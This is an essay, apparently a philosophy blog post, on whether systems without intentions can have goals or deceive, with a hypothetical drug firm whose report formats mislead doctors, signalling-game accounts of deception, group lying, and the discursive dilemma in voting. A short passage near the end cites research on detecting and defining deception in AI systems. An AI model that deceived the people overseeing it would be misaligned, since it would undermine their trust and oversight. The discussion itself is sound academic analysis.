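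Many readers defended the rule, and Alexander answered them in *Highlights From The Comments On POSIWID* (the initials of the maxim). His best argument there is about prediction. If somebody showed the hospital a cheap and easy way to cure more patients, the hospital would eventually adopt it. But if the cure rate was about to rise to seventy per cent and an adviser proposed bringing it back down by getting one of the doctors to start drinking again, the hospital would fire the adviser. We can therefore predict what the hospital does from the goal "cure as many as possible", but not from "cure two-thirds". This argument is also based on behaviour, but it uses more behaviour than Beer's rule does, including what the hospital would do in circumstances that have not arisen.

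In the comments, the writer Leah Libresco Sargeant suggested a similar test, which is whether the system would happily switch to having the good effect without the bad one if it could. The hospital would switch. Alexander found the test interesting but worried that the question may have no answer for "the system" as a whole. If a charity could do as much good without paying its chief executive, the board and the donors might be glad to stop paying, but the chief executive might not.

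Aashish Reddy replied in *Come On Scott Alexander, Obviously The Purpose Of A System Is Sometimes What It Does* (2025) that only individuals have goals, while systems have purposes, which we can infer from what they reliably do. A thermostat is for keeping a room at a certain temperature, and a bird's wings are for flying, though nobody designed the wings. (The definition of "goal" used here doesn't require a mind, so his purposes would count as goals.) His main point is that Alexander's examples, such as curing cancer and defeating Russia, involve very difficult tasks. He considers it reasonable to treat an outcome as a system's purpose when it results from incentives that somebody could change, as he thinks it does when a civil service rewards caution and slowness.

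This seems too generous. The emissions also result from something people could change, since the city could buy electric buses, but emissions are still not what the buses are for. A reformer who knows that an outcome results from a system's structure knows where to intervene, but not which of the structure's many results the system is directed at.

Another commenter, Jared Peterson, quoted the systems theorist Donella Meadows, who held that we should deduce a system's purpose by watching it for a while. Peterson added that some systems seem to adapt when people push against them and to carry on towards an outcome nobody intended. Alexander agreed that "purpose" makes sense if we need to talk about an undesigned system with no people in it. Version 3 of the drug firm behaves much as Peterson describes, but it has people in it, so it does not meet Alexander's condition.

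### Different goals, same behaviour

Looking at more behaviour does not always help. Let $R$ be a reward that assigns a number to each outcome. One agent follows the policy $\pi$ that makes the expected reward as high as possible, and another follows the policy that makes the expected value of $-R$ as low as possible. Since

$$\arg\max_\pi \mathbb{E}_\pi[R]=\arg\min_\pi \mathbb{E}_\pi[-R],$$

they do the same thing in every situation. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, use this to show how little behaviour tells us by itself. The same agent might want $R$ and be perfectly good at getting it, or want the opposite and be perfectly bad at it. No experiment can distinguish these, because they agree about every possible experiment. Simplicity doesn't help much either, since we can turn one description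 into the other by adding two minus signs.

We can choose between rival interpretations of an agent's behaviour only by assuming something about how well it pursues its goals. Lewis's Rationalization Principle is one such assumption. He holds that part of what we mean by "desire" is that people mostly act in ways that serve their desires, so a creature that always acted against its supposed desires would not have them. That seems right about such a creature, but it doesn't settle how much failure to allow when attributing goals to an ordinary agent.

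Suppose the drug firm says it wants to inform doctors, but its reports mislead them every quarter. The firm might be very good at misleading doctors or very bad at informing them. The Rationalization Principle favours the first reading, and this may be what is right about Beer's maxim. But under Charity, we must also consider the firm's evidence. If nobody has ever asked a doctor what she understood from the report, the firm can be trying to inform doctors and fail every time without being unreasonable.

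We can explain even version 2 this way. Perhaps the firm wants to inform doctors and believes that well-informed doctors prescribe more. It would then treat high sales as a sign that a format is clear, and would copy the format that sells best. A firm that cared only about sales would copy the same format. To tell the two apart, we would have to show the firm a survey in which doctors got the trial results wrong. A firm that wanted to inform doctors would change the format, but the drug firm as described would still give the bonus to the office with the highest sales.

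Statements and evidence of who lobbied whom can also help identify a goal. Alexander points out that someone who looked only at Joe Biden's restrictions on selling advanced chips to China could not have told whether he wanted to slow down Chinese AI or keep Chinese people from playing too many video games. At the drug firm, there are no statements or lobbying about misleading doctors to find.

In formal work on "as-if" agency, the same behaviour will have several readings. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) describes a system only by its inputs and outputs. It connects the system to an environment in which a "success" may occur at each step, with a probability that depends on what has happened so far. The system behaves as if it were pursuing that success with perfect rationality if no other policy gives a higher chance that success occurs at least once.

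They prove that a system is deterministic if and only if there is some such environment for which its behaviour is *uniquely* optimal. There are generally many such environments, and one can make up a goal for anything deterministic. Suppose a stone could roll at each step but never does. A coin is tossed at each step until the stone rolls, and the stone succeeds if the coin ever lands heads. A stone that never rolls is certain to succeed eventually, and any other policy has a lower chance. By this standard, the stone is a perfectly rational agent whose goal is to stay where it is.

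McGregor and colleagues conclude that the intentional stance is optional, and they doubt that we can in principle tell agents from non-agents by asking whether their behaviour is optimal for some task. They also show that whether behaviour counts as optimal can depend on what limits we assume. A system that acts at random is never uniquely optimal among all policies, but it can be among policies that use no memory. Their example comes from a puzzle about an absent-minded driver, who cannot remember whether he has already passed an exit and may do best by choosing at random.

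Dennett's criterion rules out most made-up goals. For a complicated system, the recipe used for the stone would have to specify everything the system does, so it would be no shorter than a list of its behaviour. Millhouse (2021) proposes a related test, based on how hard it is to interpret the physical system as having the pattern. If the system instantiates the pattern well, a short program should be able to compute the interpretation. Neither test obviously excludes the agent with the two minus signs, so we still need Lewis's assumption that agents mostly do what serves their desires.

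### Thermostats, markets and puppets

Critics of behaviour-based accounts object that they attribute goals to too many things. On these accounts, a thermostat would want the room to be at twenty degrees. A market would want to sell all the bread, and would turn to smuggling if the government capped the price. If an operator in the next room controlled a humanoid puppet by radio, the puppet would want whatever its movements suggested, even though it contained only motors.

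This may not be much of an objection for thermostats and markets. It doesn't seem absurd to say that a thermostat's behaviour is directed at a temperature, and having a goal requires only that. Being an agent requires more, and deserving blame presumably requires still more. The objection is serious if the account gives us no way to distinguish a market that has a goal from a crowd that just causes something.

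One reply is to attribute a goal only when doing so improves prediction. The regular emissions of New York's buses are a real pattern by Dennett's criterion, since we can describe them much more briefly than by listing each puff of exhaust. But if we treated the bus system as an agent that wanted to emit carbon dioxide, we would expect the buses to run their engines all night in the depot, and they don't. Similarly, the picnickers crowd into the shelter whenever it rains, but they would spread out if the park put up a second one, so crowding is not their goal. The behaviour-based account can therefore often separate aims from regular side effects, which the intention-based account was meant to do.

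Another reply, which Peterson's comment suggests, is to require persistence despite obstacles, but persistence alone can't be enough. A dammed river often reaches the sea by another route, and "water flows downhill" explains this without giving the river a goal. Persistence is better evidence of a goal when the system has to do something quite different to reach the same outcome, and when mentioning that outcome is the easiest way to predict what the system will do.

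The puppet passes both tests. It walks around obstacles, and we can predict it very well by treating it as a person. We can rule it out only by looking at how it works. Lewis can do this because the physical facts he starts from include the causes of Karl's movements, and he thinks beliefs and desires are physical states of Karl that play certain causal roles. The states that play those roles for the puppet belong to the operator. We might still say that the operator and the puppet together form a system that has the goal.

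A company that exists only on paper and does whatever its parent company tells it to is much like the puppet. The drug firm is different because the bonus scheme and the people who run it are parts of the firm. The scheme does rely on information from outside the firm, in the form of sales figures that come from doctors, but a thermostat also relies on outside information, the temperature of the room.

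We could also require that something inside a system represent the outcome before we say the system has a goal. That would exclude the puppet, and probably the market. It would also mean that the drug firm does not aim to mislead doctors in any version of the example, since nothing in the firm represents their being misled. But the behaviour-based account was different because it did not require an intention, and this condition would come close to requiring one.

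### The drug firm

In version 1, the hypothesis that the firm aims to mislead doctors falsely predicts that the firm would look for another format once doctors began to read the appendix. It would, however, switch to a clear format if one cost even less. Misleading doctors is therefore a side effect, as it was on the intention-based account.

Lewis should attribute the same goals to the firm in versions 2 and 3, because he counts what a system would have done among the facts that settle its goals. If a regulator had banned the format in version 2, the offices would presumably have tried others and ended up in the same place. The ban in version 3 gives us better evidence about the firm's goals, because we see the firm overcome an obstacle, but it doesn't change those goals.

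The aim that fits best is sales. "The firm aims to mislead doctors" and "the firm aims to sell medicines" predict the same behaviour as long as misleading formats sell best. But if a clear format sold better, perhaps because a large hospital group started checking the appendix before buying, the offices would copy the clear format, which only the second description predicts.

It seems more accurate to say that the firm aims at sales, and happens to get them by misleading doctors, than to say that it aims to mislead doctors. Misleading doctors could be a goal even if it were only a means to sales. We say that a chess program wants to take its opponent's queen, although it would let the queen go in order to win. But the program's calculations keep track of the queen, whereas the firm's bonus scheme tracks only sales. If a medical journal corrected the doctors' mistake and they went on prescribing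 as before out of habit, the firm would not react, because its sales figures would look the same.

Someone who is content with useful predictions could still say that the firm in version 3 aims to mislead. That description would help a regulator who has never heard of the bonus scheme predict how the firm will respond to a ban. In version 1, the firm will adopt the next cheapest format, which may well be a clear one. In version 3, the regulator should expect the firm to keep replacing banned formats with other misleading ones for years.

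## Deception that no one intends

On the traditional definition, deceiving someone means giving her a false belief on purpose, according to *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling* by Fallis and Peter J. Lewis (not the David Lewis who imagined Karl). The doctors in the drug firm example have false beliefs, but nobody at the firm intends them to, so the firm isn't deceiving them by this definition. A regulator who watched this go on for years would probably still say that the firm was deceiving doctors.

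The requirement of intent is there to exclude accidents. The philosopher Alfred Mele once told his son that some keys were on Mele's desk when they were somewhere else. Mele thinks he deceived his son unintentionally, because one dictionary sense of "deceive" is to cause someone to believe what is false. Most people would say he made a mistake. A definition of deception has to distinguish it from such mistakes, and requiring intent does so, because when a person misleads someone on purpose, it is clearly no accident that the other person is misled.

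An outcome that no one intends is not always an accident. The appearance of some butterflies misleads predators, and some animals give false alarm calls to frighten competitors away from food. Butterflies presumably have no intentions about what birds believe, yet it is no accident that they mislead birds. Biologists and philosophers who want to call this deception must distinguish it from error without relying on intention.

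### Signals that pay

One proposal defines a deceptive signal as a misleading signal that benefits the sender. Brian Skyrms developed an influential formal version of this idea using the sender-receiver games that David Lewis introduced in 1969. In these games, the sender knows the state of the world and sends a signal. The receiver sees only the signal and chooses an act. Both players' payoffs depend on the act and the state of the world.

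Skyrms counts a signal as misinformation if it lowers the probability of the true state or raises the probability of a false one. He calls it deception if the sender sends it systematically and benefits at the receiver's expense. He decides who benefits by comparing what each party gets with what they would have got if the receiver had known the truth.

Fallis and Lewis illustrate this with an imaginary species whose females are terrestrial, amphibious or purely aquatic, each with probability 1/3. A male has to choose where to mate. The female's payoff comes first in each cell:

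| | Land | Water | Beach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrestrial | 2, 10 | 0, 0 | 10, 8 |
| Amphibious | 0, 0 | 2, 10 | 10, 8 |
| Aquatic | 0, 0 | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |

Suppose that terrestrial and amphibious females send one signal and aquatic females send another. A male who receives the first signal knows only that the female is not aquatic. His average payoff is then 5 on land, 5 in water and 8 on the beach, so he takes her to the beach. If she is amphibious, her signal is deceptive by Skyrms's definition, because it raises the probability that she is terrestrial from 1/3 to 1/2 and leaves her better off and him worse off. She gets 10 and he gets 8, whereas she would have got 2 and he would have got 10 if he had known she was amphibious.

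But her signal amounts to "I am either terrestrial or amphibious", which is true. Fallis and Lewis agree with Skyrms that deceptive signals are misleading signals that benefit the sender, but they think his test for being misled is too broad. Someone can be misled without acquiring a false belief, they say, if her credences (how likely she takes things to be) end up further from the truth. This male's credences move closer to it. If we measure their inaccuracy by adding up the squared errors, it falls from

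$$\left(\tfrac13\right)^2+\left(\tfrac23\right)^2+\left(\tfrac13\right)^2=\tfrac23 \quad\text{to}\quad \left(\tfrac12\right)^2+\left(\tfrac12\right)^2+0^2=\tfrac12.$$

The drug firm's reports are also true, so it matters how we decide whether they have misled a doctor. Suppose a medicine helps 40 per cent of patients, and two doctors both estimate 60 per cent after reading the report. The first had guessed 45 per cent beforehand, so she is now further from the truth. The second had guessed 10 per cent, so she is now closer to it. It would be odd if the firm had misled only the first doctor, since both now hold the same false belief for the same reason. Perhaps we should compare the second doctor's estimate with the one she would have formed from a clearer report.

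Version 1 of the drug firm raises a different problem, about benefit. Fallis and Lewis explain that if a sender benefits from a misleading signal, a mechanism such as natural selection reinforces the sending of it, so the receiver's error is no accident. In version 1 too, misled doctors presumably prescribe more, so the firm makes more money than it would if they knew the truth, but the extra money has nothing to do with why the firm keeps the format. The firm therefore deceives doctors if a deceptive signal only has to mislead and benefit the sender, but not if the benefit also has to be what keeps the signal in use. The second definition seems better, because the firm benefits only by luck in version 1.

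On Jonathan Birch's account, a deceptive signal gets the receiver to do something that would be good for receivers in some other state of the world, by making that state seem more likely than it is. The signal must also be part of a strategy that selection has maintained at least partly because receivers respond this way. Prescribing more of the medicine, as doctors do, would be right if it worked as well as the front page suggests. The firm therefore deceives doctors in version 2, where the format survives because they respond this way, but not in version 1, where it survives because it is cheap.

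### Misleading as a function

Vladimir Krstić argues that people deceive whenever the function of their behaviour is to mislead, whether or not they intend it. He adapts an account of animal deception by Marc Artiga and Cédric Paternotte, who don't require the deceiver to benefit. Krstić sets out four conditions:

1. The behaviour has a certain result, usually one that benefits the deceiver.
2. It produces that result by misleading.
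3. Misleading is its function.
4. It helps to mislead someone, at least partly because that is its function.

His main example is a predatory firefly. Males of the genus *Photinus* flash as they fly over a meadow, and females of their species on the ground flash back if they are ready to mate. A female of another genus, *Photuris*, may give the same reply and eat the male that comes down. Her flash brings her food by misleading the male, and natural selection preserved it for that reason, so misleading is its function. When a male is fooled, all four conditions are met. As far as the female is concerned, flashing makes food come down, and she need not know anything about what the male believes.

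Krstić holds that only the third and fourth conditions are needed for deception. A hog-nosed snake plays dead to deter predators, but if it misleads an animal that had no interest in eating it, that is still deception, even though the snake gains nothing. A man who tells you that a distant uncle has left you a fortune deceives you if you believe him, even if you don't have the ten dollars he wants for the transfer fee. If you don't believe him but send the money out of pity, he gets what he wanted without deceiving you. The first two conditions explain why deceivers behave as they do.

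Krstić therefore calls an agent deceitful only if it intends to mislead. An agent is deceptive if its behaviour has the function of misleading, even without that intention, as with the firefly.

The definition of function used here comes from Justin Garson. A thing's function is whatever it did in the past that helped things of its kind multiply or last better than their rivals in a population. The rivals must affect one another's chances of multiplying or lasting. Zebras' stripes, for example, have the function of deterring biting flies because doing so helped striped zebras leave more offspring than stripeless ones. Connections between brain cells do not reproduce, but they can also acquire functions because some of them last while their neighbours disappear.

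Garson adds that when a thing has a chain of effects, its function is the first activity in the chain. The function of the heart is to beat, although many people would say, more loosely, that it is to pump blood. The circulation of the blood is a beneficial result of the beating. Krstić needs this rule to say that the function of the firefly's flash is to mislead males. Without the rule, it would be at least as natural to say that the flash's function is to bring in food.

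The rule may not give Krstić the answer he needs. A flash has to stimulate a male's eyes before it can mislead him, so if we always take the first effect, the flash's function is to stimulate eyes, and misleading him is just another result. Krstić could reply that we should count only effects that distinguish the flashes that spread from the ones that didn't. Any flash stimulates the male's eyes, but only certain flashes make him expect a mate. Misleading him would then be the first effect that counts, and getting food would come after it.

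Victims can learn to discount a misleading signal, which raises the question of whether it is still deceptive. *Maybe Lying Can't Exist* considers prey that have adapted to a predator which copies their mating signal. If the prey have come to treat the signal as equally likely to come from a mate or a predator, it no longer moves their beliefs in the wrong direction. The post reports that Fallis and Lewis accept that the signal is then not deceptive, although they agree that it seems to be. On Krstić's account, the signal can keep the function of misleading after it has stopped misleading anyone. Similarly, if doctors had all learned to distrust the front page of a drug firm's reports, the reports would still have the function of misleading them, but nobody would be deceived.

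### People in the firefly's position

Krstić thinks that people are often in the same position as the firefly. He describes a job candidate called Penniless, who has spent years looking for an academic post and has lost faith in his research. Penniless follows common advice not to be himself at interviews and presents himself as a calm professional with a well-organised research programme, thinking only of getting the job.

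The four conditions seem to apply. Penniless's behaviour gets him the job because the committee thinks he is more confident than he is. Committees are more likely to hire desperate candidates who mislead them than those who tell them the truth, and Krstić thinks this selection pressure gives such behaviour its function. When the committee believes the performance, Penniless has deceived them.

Krstić argues that an interview can deceive even if everybody knows it is a performance, just as bluffs work in poker even though players know their opponents bluff. A committee that expects some acting can't tell which parts are acted.

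Another objection is that Penniless must realise that he is misleading the committee. If he accepts this as part of getting the job, he intends it *obliquely* and is therefore deceitful. In the same way, a man who bombs a bus to kill his wife obliquely intends to kill the other passengers. Krstić replies that some candidates don't realise what they are doing. That may be true of a few, but it is hard to act calm for an hour without noticing that you are acting.

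Krstić's belladonna example is a better case of unintended deception. Women in Renaissance Venice used an extract of the plant to enlarge their pupils, because people considered large pupils attractive in themselves, as one might consider blue eyes. Recent studies show that pupils grow when people look at someone they find sexually stimulating. Krstić infers that men found these women attractive because the women seemed to be aroused. Nobody in Venice knew about this effect, so the women could not have intended to seem aroused, even obliquely.

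That settles what the women intended, but it is less clear that anyone was misled. Men may have been drawn to large pupils without forming any impression about arousal. The preference could have evolved because large pupils used to indicate interest, without the men themselves drawing that conclusion. The drug firm is a clearer example than belladonna of people being misled, because the doctors have a false belief about the medicines.

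Krstić considers the objection that his argument is circular, because he uses the examples to support his theory and the theory to show that the examples involve deception. He replies that other theories of animal deception, which were not designed to support his, also classify the examples as deception. Penniless sends a misleading signal and benefits from it, which satisfies the sender-benefit account. He also exploits the committee's habit of hiring professional candidates, which satisfies Birch's account.

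This answers the charge in its simplest form. But a supporter of the traditional definition can accept all these theories for fireflies and deny that any of them applies to people, who can form intentions. So it matters whether there is evidence from outside biology. Krstić points out that people feel tricked when they find out somebody misrepresented himself at an interview or on a first date, though this may be because they assume he did it on purpose. We would need to know whether they still feel tricked once they are sure he didn't.

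*Deception as Mimicry* defends functional accounts against objections by Birch and by Fallis and Lewis, and proposes that deception is a kind of mimicry. The drug firm's reports might fit this account, since they look like reports whose front page a busy doctor can safely rely on.

### Lies told by groups

The deceivers discussed so far have been single animals or people. The simplest way to extend a definition to groups is to put the group in the person's place, and philosophers have mostly done this for lying. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception*, no definition of lying is universally accepted, but many people think that a liar asserts something she believes to be false, intending to deceive by it. A group would then lie if the group itself asserted something it believed to be false, intending to deceive.

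Jennifer Lackey uses a tobacco company to test what this implies about group belief. Its board members all believe that smoking is addictive and bad for health. Because so much money is at stake, they agree that the company's official position will be that smoking is neither. The company publishes this position in its advertisements, which is a clear case of a group lying.

But the company is sincere on one non-summative view of group belief, described in a post on the Oxford University Press blog. On this view, a group believes whatever its members jointly agree to let stand as its opinion, so the board's agreement would be enough for the tobacco company to believe that smoking is safe. Lackey concludes that the view must be wrong, because a company can't make its lies sincere by agreeing to them.

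The board in Lackey's example knows the truth and wants to hide it. Nobody at the drug firm is in that position, and the firm's reports contain no false statements, so the firm doesn't lie on this definition.

Neri Marsili removes the intention to deceive from the definition of a group lie. The division of labour in organisations gives one reason to do this. A press officer who reads out a false statement because her manager told her to may only want to keep her job, and may not care whether anybody believes it. Lackey also allows groups to make assertions through a spokesperson. Suppose a reporter asks a company's spokesman whether its painkiller is safe, and he says yes because nobody has shown him the data. The company may have asserted something it believes to be false even though the spokesman was sincere, and it is hard to say who intended to deceive the reporter.

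The drug firm is not lying on Marsili's definition, even though that definition does not require an intention to deceive. A lie must be an insincere assertion, and in its reports the firm asserts only what it accepts. The firm may still be deceiving doctors, since it is possible to deceive people by telling them only the truth.

In real cases it may also be unclear which group did the deceiving. In the 1950s, several American tobacco companies hired a public relations firm and set up a joint research committee, which presented the link between smoking and cancer as an open question. On a network account of tobacco disinformation, a diffuse network of organisations and people was responsible, rather than a group agent. Such a network is a poor candidate for having an intention of its own, because no board speaks for all of it and its parts may have had different beliefs and purposes. But many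 people in the network did intend to mislead smokers, so the network account is mainly about who was responsible and does not show that nobody intended the deception.

### When the drug firm deceives

On Krstić's account, the firm deceives doctors in versions 2 and 3 but only misleads them in version 1. In version 1, if the format has a function at all, it is something like saving the firm money, and misleading doctors is a side effect. In versions 2 and 3, the winning formats spread because they increase sales by misleading doctors, so the firm is deceptive without being deceitful.

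This depends on whether the bonus scheme is selection in Garson's sense. Selection requires a population whose members affect one another's chances. The regional formats meet this condition because only one office wins the bonus and its format displaces the others. The formats must also multiply or last at different rates, and they do because the offices copy the winner. The people who copy it are trying to win the bonus, so the process is not blind in the way that natural selection is. But Garson's theory covers things that brains learn from reward, and it does not require the selecting process to be free of intentions. The format still spread because of what it did to doctors, which is what matters for the theory.

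The description of version 2 guarantees that it did, but an investigator at a real firm would have to find out. Suppose ten offices each use a different format, one of which is misleading, and sales depend entirely on luck. One of the ten formats would still win the first bonus and spread to every office. There is a one in ten chance that it would be the misleading one, which would then have spread without being selected *for* misleading anyone. The investigator could not rule this out just because every office uses the format. She would have to check whether offices sold more after adopting it.

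Version 3 gives her better evidence. After the ban, the offices try a range of new formats, and one that misleads doctors wins again. If one in ten formats misled doctors each time and sales depended only on luck, the chance of a misleading format winning both times would be one in a hundred. It is much more likely that misleading doctors helps a format win.

The second format also helps us apply Garson's rule about the first effect in the chain. The winning formats in versions 2 and 3 share two effects: they mislead doctors and sell medicines. The misleading comes first, so under the rule it is the function, and sales are the benefit that results from it. If we looked only at version 2, we might say that the format's function is to keep doctors from reading the appendix, and that misleading them is a result. But the format that replaces it in version 3 misleads doctors in a different way,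 perhaps with a flattering scale on a graph, so keeping doctors from the appendix is not an effect the two formats share.

On the behaviour-based account, by contrast, the firm aims at sales. The two answers need not conflict, because the function belongs to the practice of sending out reports in a certain format, while the goal belongs to the firm. Similarly, the function of an animal's heart is to beat, even when the animal's goal is to find water. If "the firm aims to mislead doctors" means that the firm has a practice with that function, it is true in versions 2 and 3. If it means that the whole firm's behaviour is directed at misleading doctors, the practice's function is not enough to show it.

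Because functions depend on history, the account awkwardly implies that when an office first tries the second misleading format in version 3, the firm is not yet deceiving anyone with it. The format misleads doctors as much then as it will a year later, but it has not yet been kept or copied, so it does not yet have the function of misleading them. If one doctor read the first report and another read the fifth, the account would count only one of them as deceived. Treating both formats as instances of a single selected practice, using whatever misleads, would avoid this result, but the offices copy particular formats, and nobody there copies a general policy of misleading people.

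The traditional definition also makes deception depend on the sender's intention, which the doctor cannot see. If two colleagues sent her identical letters, one in error and one to trick her, only the second would be deceiving her. Krstić's definition makes deception depend instead on the history of what the sender does. The doctor cannot see that either, but a regulator can look it up in the records of which office used which format and what it sold.

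The regulator would find a much simpler kind of deception than a con man's. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, describe a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet and then plays in the garden. The dog may be trying to affect what its owner believes, or it may only have learned that whining opens the door. They suggest watching what it does when the owner is clearly sceptical. If it carries on, it has probably just learned a response. The drug firm would carry on too, since its offices would not drop a format that doctors had begun to distrust until a quarter's sales figures came in. Angelou and Smith (2025), in *A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector*, hold that strategic deception requires beliefs about other agents' mental states. At the firm, nobody's beliefs about the doctors' mental states affect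 which format wins.

Researchers who study AI deception face a similar choice of definition. Ward, Toni and Belardinelli offer a functional definition for learning agents in *Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games*. Thormann (2026) objects in *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes* that purely behavioural definitions don't consistently separate deception from error.

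Krstić's definition is about what a person's behaviour is for, so applying it to the firm assumes that the firm itself sends the reports. The definition may also apply to the employees. The designer who lays out the front page uses a format whose function is to mislead, which would make her deceptive although she has never thought about what doctors believe. Someone can be deceptive in this sense without being to blame, so a regulator who wanted to blame the firm would need more than the function of its format. If the ten offices were separate companies, each copying whichever competitor sold the most, the format would have the same function and doctors would be just as misled, but there would be no single firm to hold responsible.

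## How voting can commit a group to what every member rejects

Unlike ten competitors, a single firm can reach a decision as a group. Christian List and Philip Pettit think some groups reach decisions in a way that gives them attitudes of their own. Their argument starts from a puzzle about voting.

Suppose a company's three board members, Ames, Boyd and Cole, are considering whether to buy a rival. They agree that the company should buy it if and only if the purchase is affordable, legal and profitable. Each member accepts a different two of these three premises.

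| | Affordable? | Legal? | Profitable? | Buy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ames | yes | yes | no | no |
| Boyd | yes | no | yes | no |
| Cole | no | yes | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes | no |

Each premise passes by two votes to one, so the board is committed to buying. But Ames thinks the purchase would lose money, Boyd thinks it would break the law and Cole thinks the company can't afford it, so all three think the company shouldn't buy. If the board took a majority vote on every question, it would hold that the purchase meets all the conditions for buying and also that the company shouldn't buy.

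None of the members has reasoned incorrectly. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, explain that the problem arises because the majority for each premise consists of different people. A member will vote to buy only if she accepts every premise, and here nobody does. In their own example, three employees each have a different reason for refusing to give up a pay rise to pay for a guard against electrocution. Legal scholars had already noticed the problem in courts. Two of three judges may find that there was a valid contract, and a different two that the defendant's behaviour would have breached it, although only one judge thinks the defendant is liable. List and Pettit call the general problem the discursive dilemma.

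The votes can take place at different meetings. A political party might decide in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence, each time by a majority. When it decides in September whether to cut other spending, its earlier decisions may commit it to a cut that most members oppose.

### The impossibility theorem

List and Pettit prove that changing the voting rule will not solve the problem, because no rule can meet all of the following conditions.

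- Universal domain: the rule must work whatever the members think, as long as each member's own judgments are rational.
- Collective rationality: the group's judgments must be rational too. For every proposition on the agenda, the group must accept either it or its negation, and never both. The group must also accept any proposition on the agenda that follows from others it accepts.
- Anonymity: the result must stay the same if the members swap opinions with one another.
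- Systematicity: whether the group accepts a proposition must depend only on which members accept it, and must depend on this in the same way for every proposition.

To put systematicity more exactly, let $\delta_i(\varphi)$ be 1 if member $i$ accepts the proposition $\varphi$ and 0 if she doesn't. There must then be a single function $f$ such that, for every $\varphi$ on the agenda, the group accepts $\varphi$ exactly when

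$$f(\delta_1(\varphi),\dots,\delta_n(\varphi))=1.$$

The theorem applies to any group of two or more people whose agenda contains two separate propositions, $P$ and $Q$, along with "$P$ and $Q$" and its negation. To see why, suppose everyone on the board now agrees that the purchase is legal, so they only have to decide whether it is affordable ($P$) and profitable ($Q$). Ames accepts both, Boyd accepts only $P$, and Cole accepts only $Q$. Two members therefore accept $P$, two accept $Q$, and two accept "not both $P$ and $Q$".

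Anonymity and systematicity together imply that propositions with equally many supporters get the same result. So the board must accept all three of these propositions or none. If it accepts all three, it contradicts itself. If it accepts none, it has rejected "not both", so it must accept "$P$ and $Q$". But that implies $P$, which the board has not accepted.

The same argument works for larger boards with an odd number of members. We add members in pairs, one who accepts both $P$ and $Q$ and one who rejects both, which keeps the three totals equal. If the board has an even number of members, we can have half accept "$P$ and $Q$" and half reject it. The board must then accept both that proposition and its negation, or neither.

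This argument applies however many votes a proposition needs to pass, so requiring two-thirds instead of a simple majority would not help. With an odd number of members, majority voting meets every condition except collective rationality, which it sometimes violates, as it did in the table. The problem arises only when the propositions are connected. In *Propositionwise judgment aggregation*, Dietrich and List (2009) identify exactly which agendas allow a group to decide each proposition separately while meeting further requirements such as anonymity.

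A group has to give up one of the other conditions or accept less than full rationality. It could give up anonymity by letting Ames decide everything. It could give up universal domain if its members could be lined up from left to right so that, on every question, all the supporters stood to one side of all the opponents. The majority would then always agree with the member in the middle. This board can't be lined up that way, because whoever stands in the middle rejects a premise that both of the others accept. Requiring unanimity would leave gaps in the board's judgments, since it would agree not to buy but have no view on any of the premises.

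Under a premise-based procedure, the board votes only on the premises and accepts whatever conclusion follows. This gives up systematicity, because the board rejects "the purchase is unaffordable", which one member supports, but accepts "the company should buy", which no member supports. The board could instead vote only on the conclusion, but then it would decide against buying without settling which premise is false. List and Pettit point out that logic doesn't determine which propositions a group should treat as premises. For example, someone who is certain that the purchase would be a mistake can infer that one of the premises must be false.

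### From votes to group agents

A group that pursues a purpose over time needs judgments consistent enough to act on. The theorem shows that adopting the majority's view of each question won't always produce them, so the group needs a way to form judgments that may differ from its members'. List and Pettit argue in their book *Group Agency* (2011) that a group that does this reliably can be an agent in its own right. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Pettit's reason is that such a group shows all the marks of an agent and revises its picture of the world in light of evidence.

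Suppose the board follows a premise-based procedure. An investor who knows only that all three members oppose the purchase will predict that the company won't make an offer. An investor who treats the board as an agent that wants to buy because it thinks its conditions are met will correctly predict an offer.

Pettit (2014) also argues that such agents are not fictions. Moen disagrees, and *Groups as fictional agents* (2023) describes the three kinds of fiction that Pettit considers. One is a figure of speech, as in Anthony Quinton's summative view, which treats talk of what a group thinks as shorthand for what its members think. But "the board thinks the company should buy" cannot be shorthand for what the members think about buying, since they all think the opposite.

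Another kind of fiction comes from Thomas Hobbes, who held that a group can speak only through a representative. If the representative is an assembly, "the voice of the greater number" counts as the voice of all. Pettit replies that majority votes may contradict one another, as they do in the bottom row of the table.

Groups might also be useful theoretical fictions. Scholars of international relations often model a country as a single agent that wants to spend less on defence and has beliefs about what its neighbour will spend, without supposing that the country really is an agent. Here Pettit relies on Dennett's view that anything we can successfully interpret as an agent is one. He accepts that talk of what the bond market wants is only a metaphor, but thinks some organised groups meet this condition.

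The first two replies depend on the discursive dilemma and seem right, though limited. The third also depends on a behaviour-based account of agency, so it won't persuade anyone who agrees with Searle that all intentions are in individual brains.

### How the board's view depends on its members

List and Pettit explain in *Group Agency and Supervenience* (2006) how the board's attitudes can depend on its members' attitudes even when it wants what no member wants. One set of facts supervenes on another if there can be no difference in the first without a difference in the second. List and Pettit hold that a group's judgments supervene on its members' judgments, but that the dependence is "setwise", meaning that the group's judgment on one proposition depends on what the members think about many propositions, not just that one.

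Suppose a second board follows the same procedure, and all three of its members think the purchase would be legal and profitable but unaffordable. Every member of both boards is against buying. But the first board is committed to buying and the second is not, because the two boards' members hold different opinions on the premises. The procedure and every member's opinion on every premise are together enough to determine what the board thinks.

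*Group Agency* goes further and claims that facts about group agents are not readily reducible to facts about individuals and can't be predicted from them. *How to Be a Redundant Realist* (2012) argues that neither claim follows from the voting results. The board example supports this criticism, since anyone who has the table and knows the procedure can work out in a few seconds that the board will decide to buy. A large company would require the same kind of calculation, though it would take much longer.

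The criticism still leaves a good reason to talk about the board's attitudes, which is that they let us predict what the board will do without knowing how each member voted. Three people can answer three yes-or-no questions in 512 ways, and in 64 of them every premise gets a majority. If we know that the board accepts all three premises, we can predict an offer without knowing which of the 64 occurred. List and Pettit compare this to predicting what a person will do without knowing the state of her neurons. This weaker claim doesn't show that we couldn't manage without talking about the board's attitudes.

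### What no member favours and what no member intends

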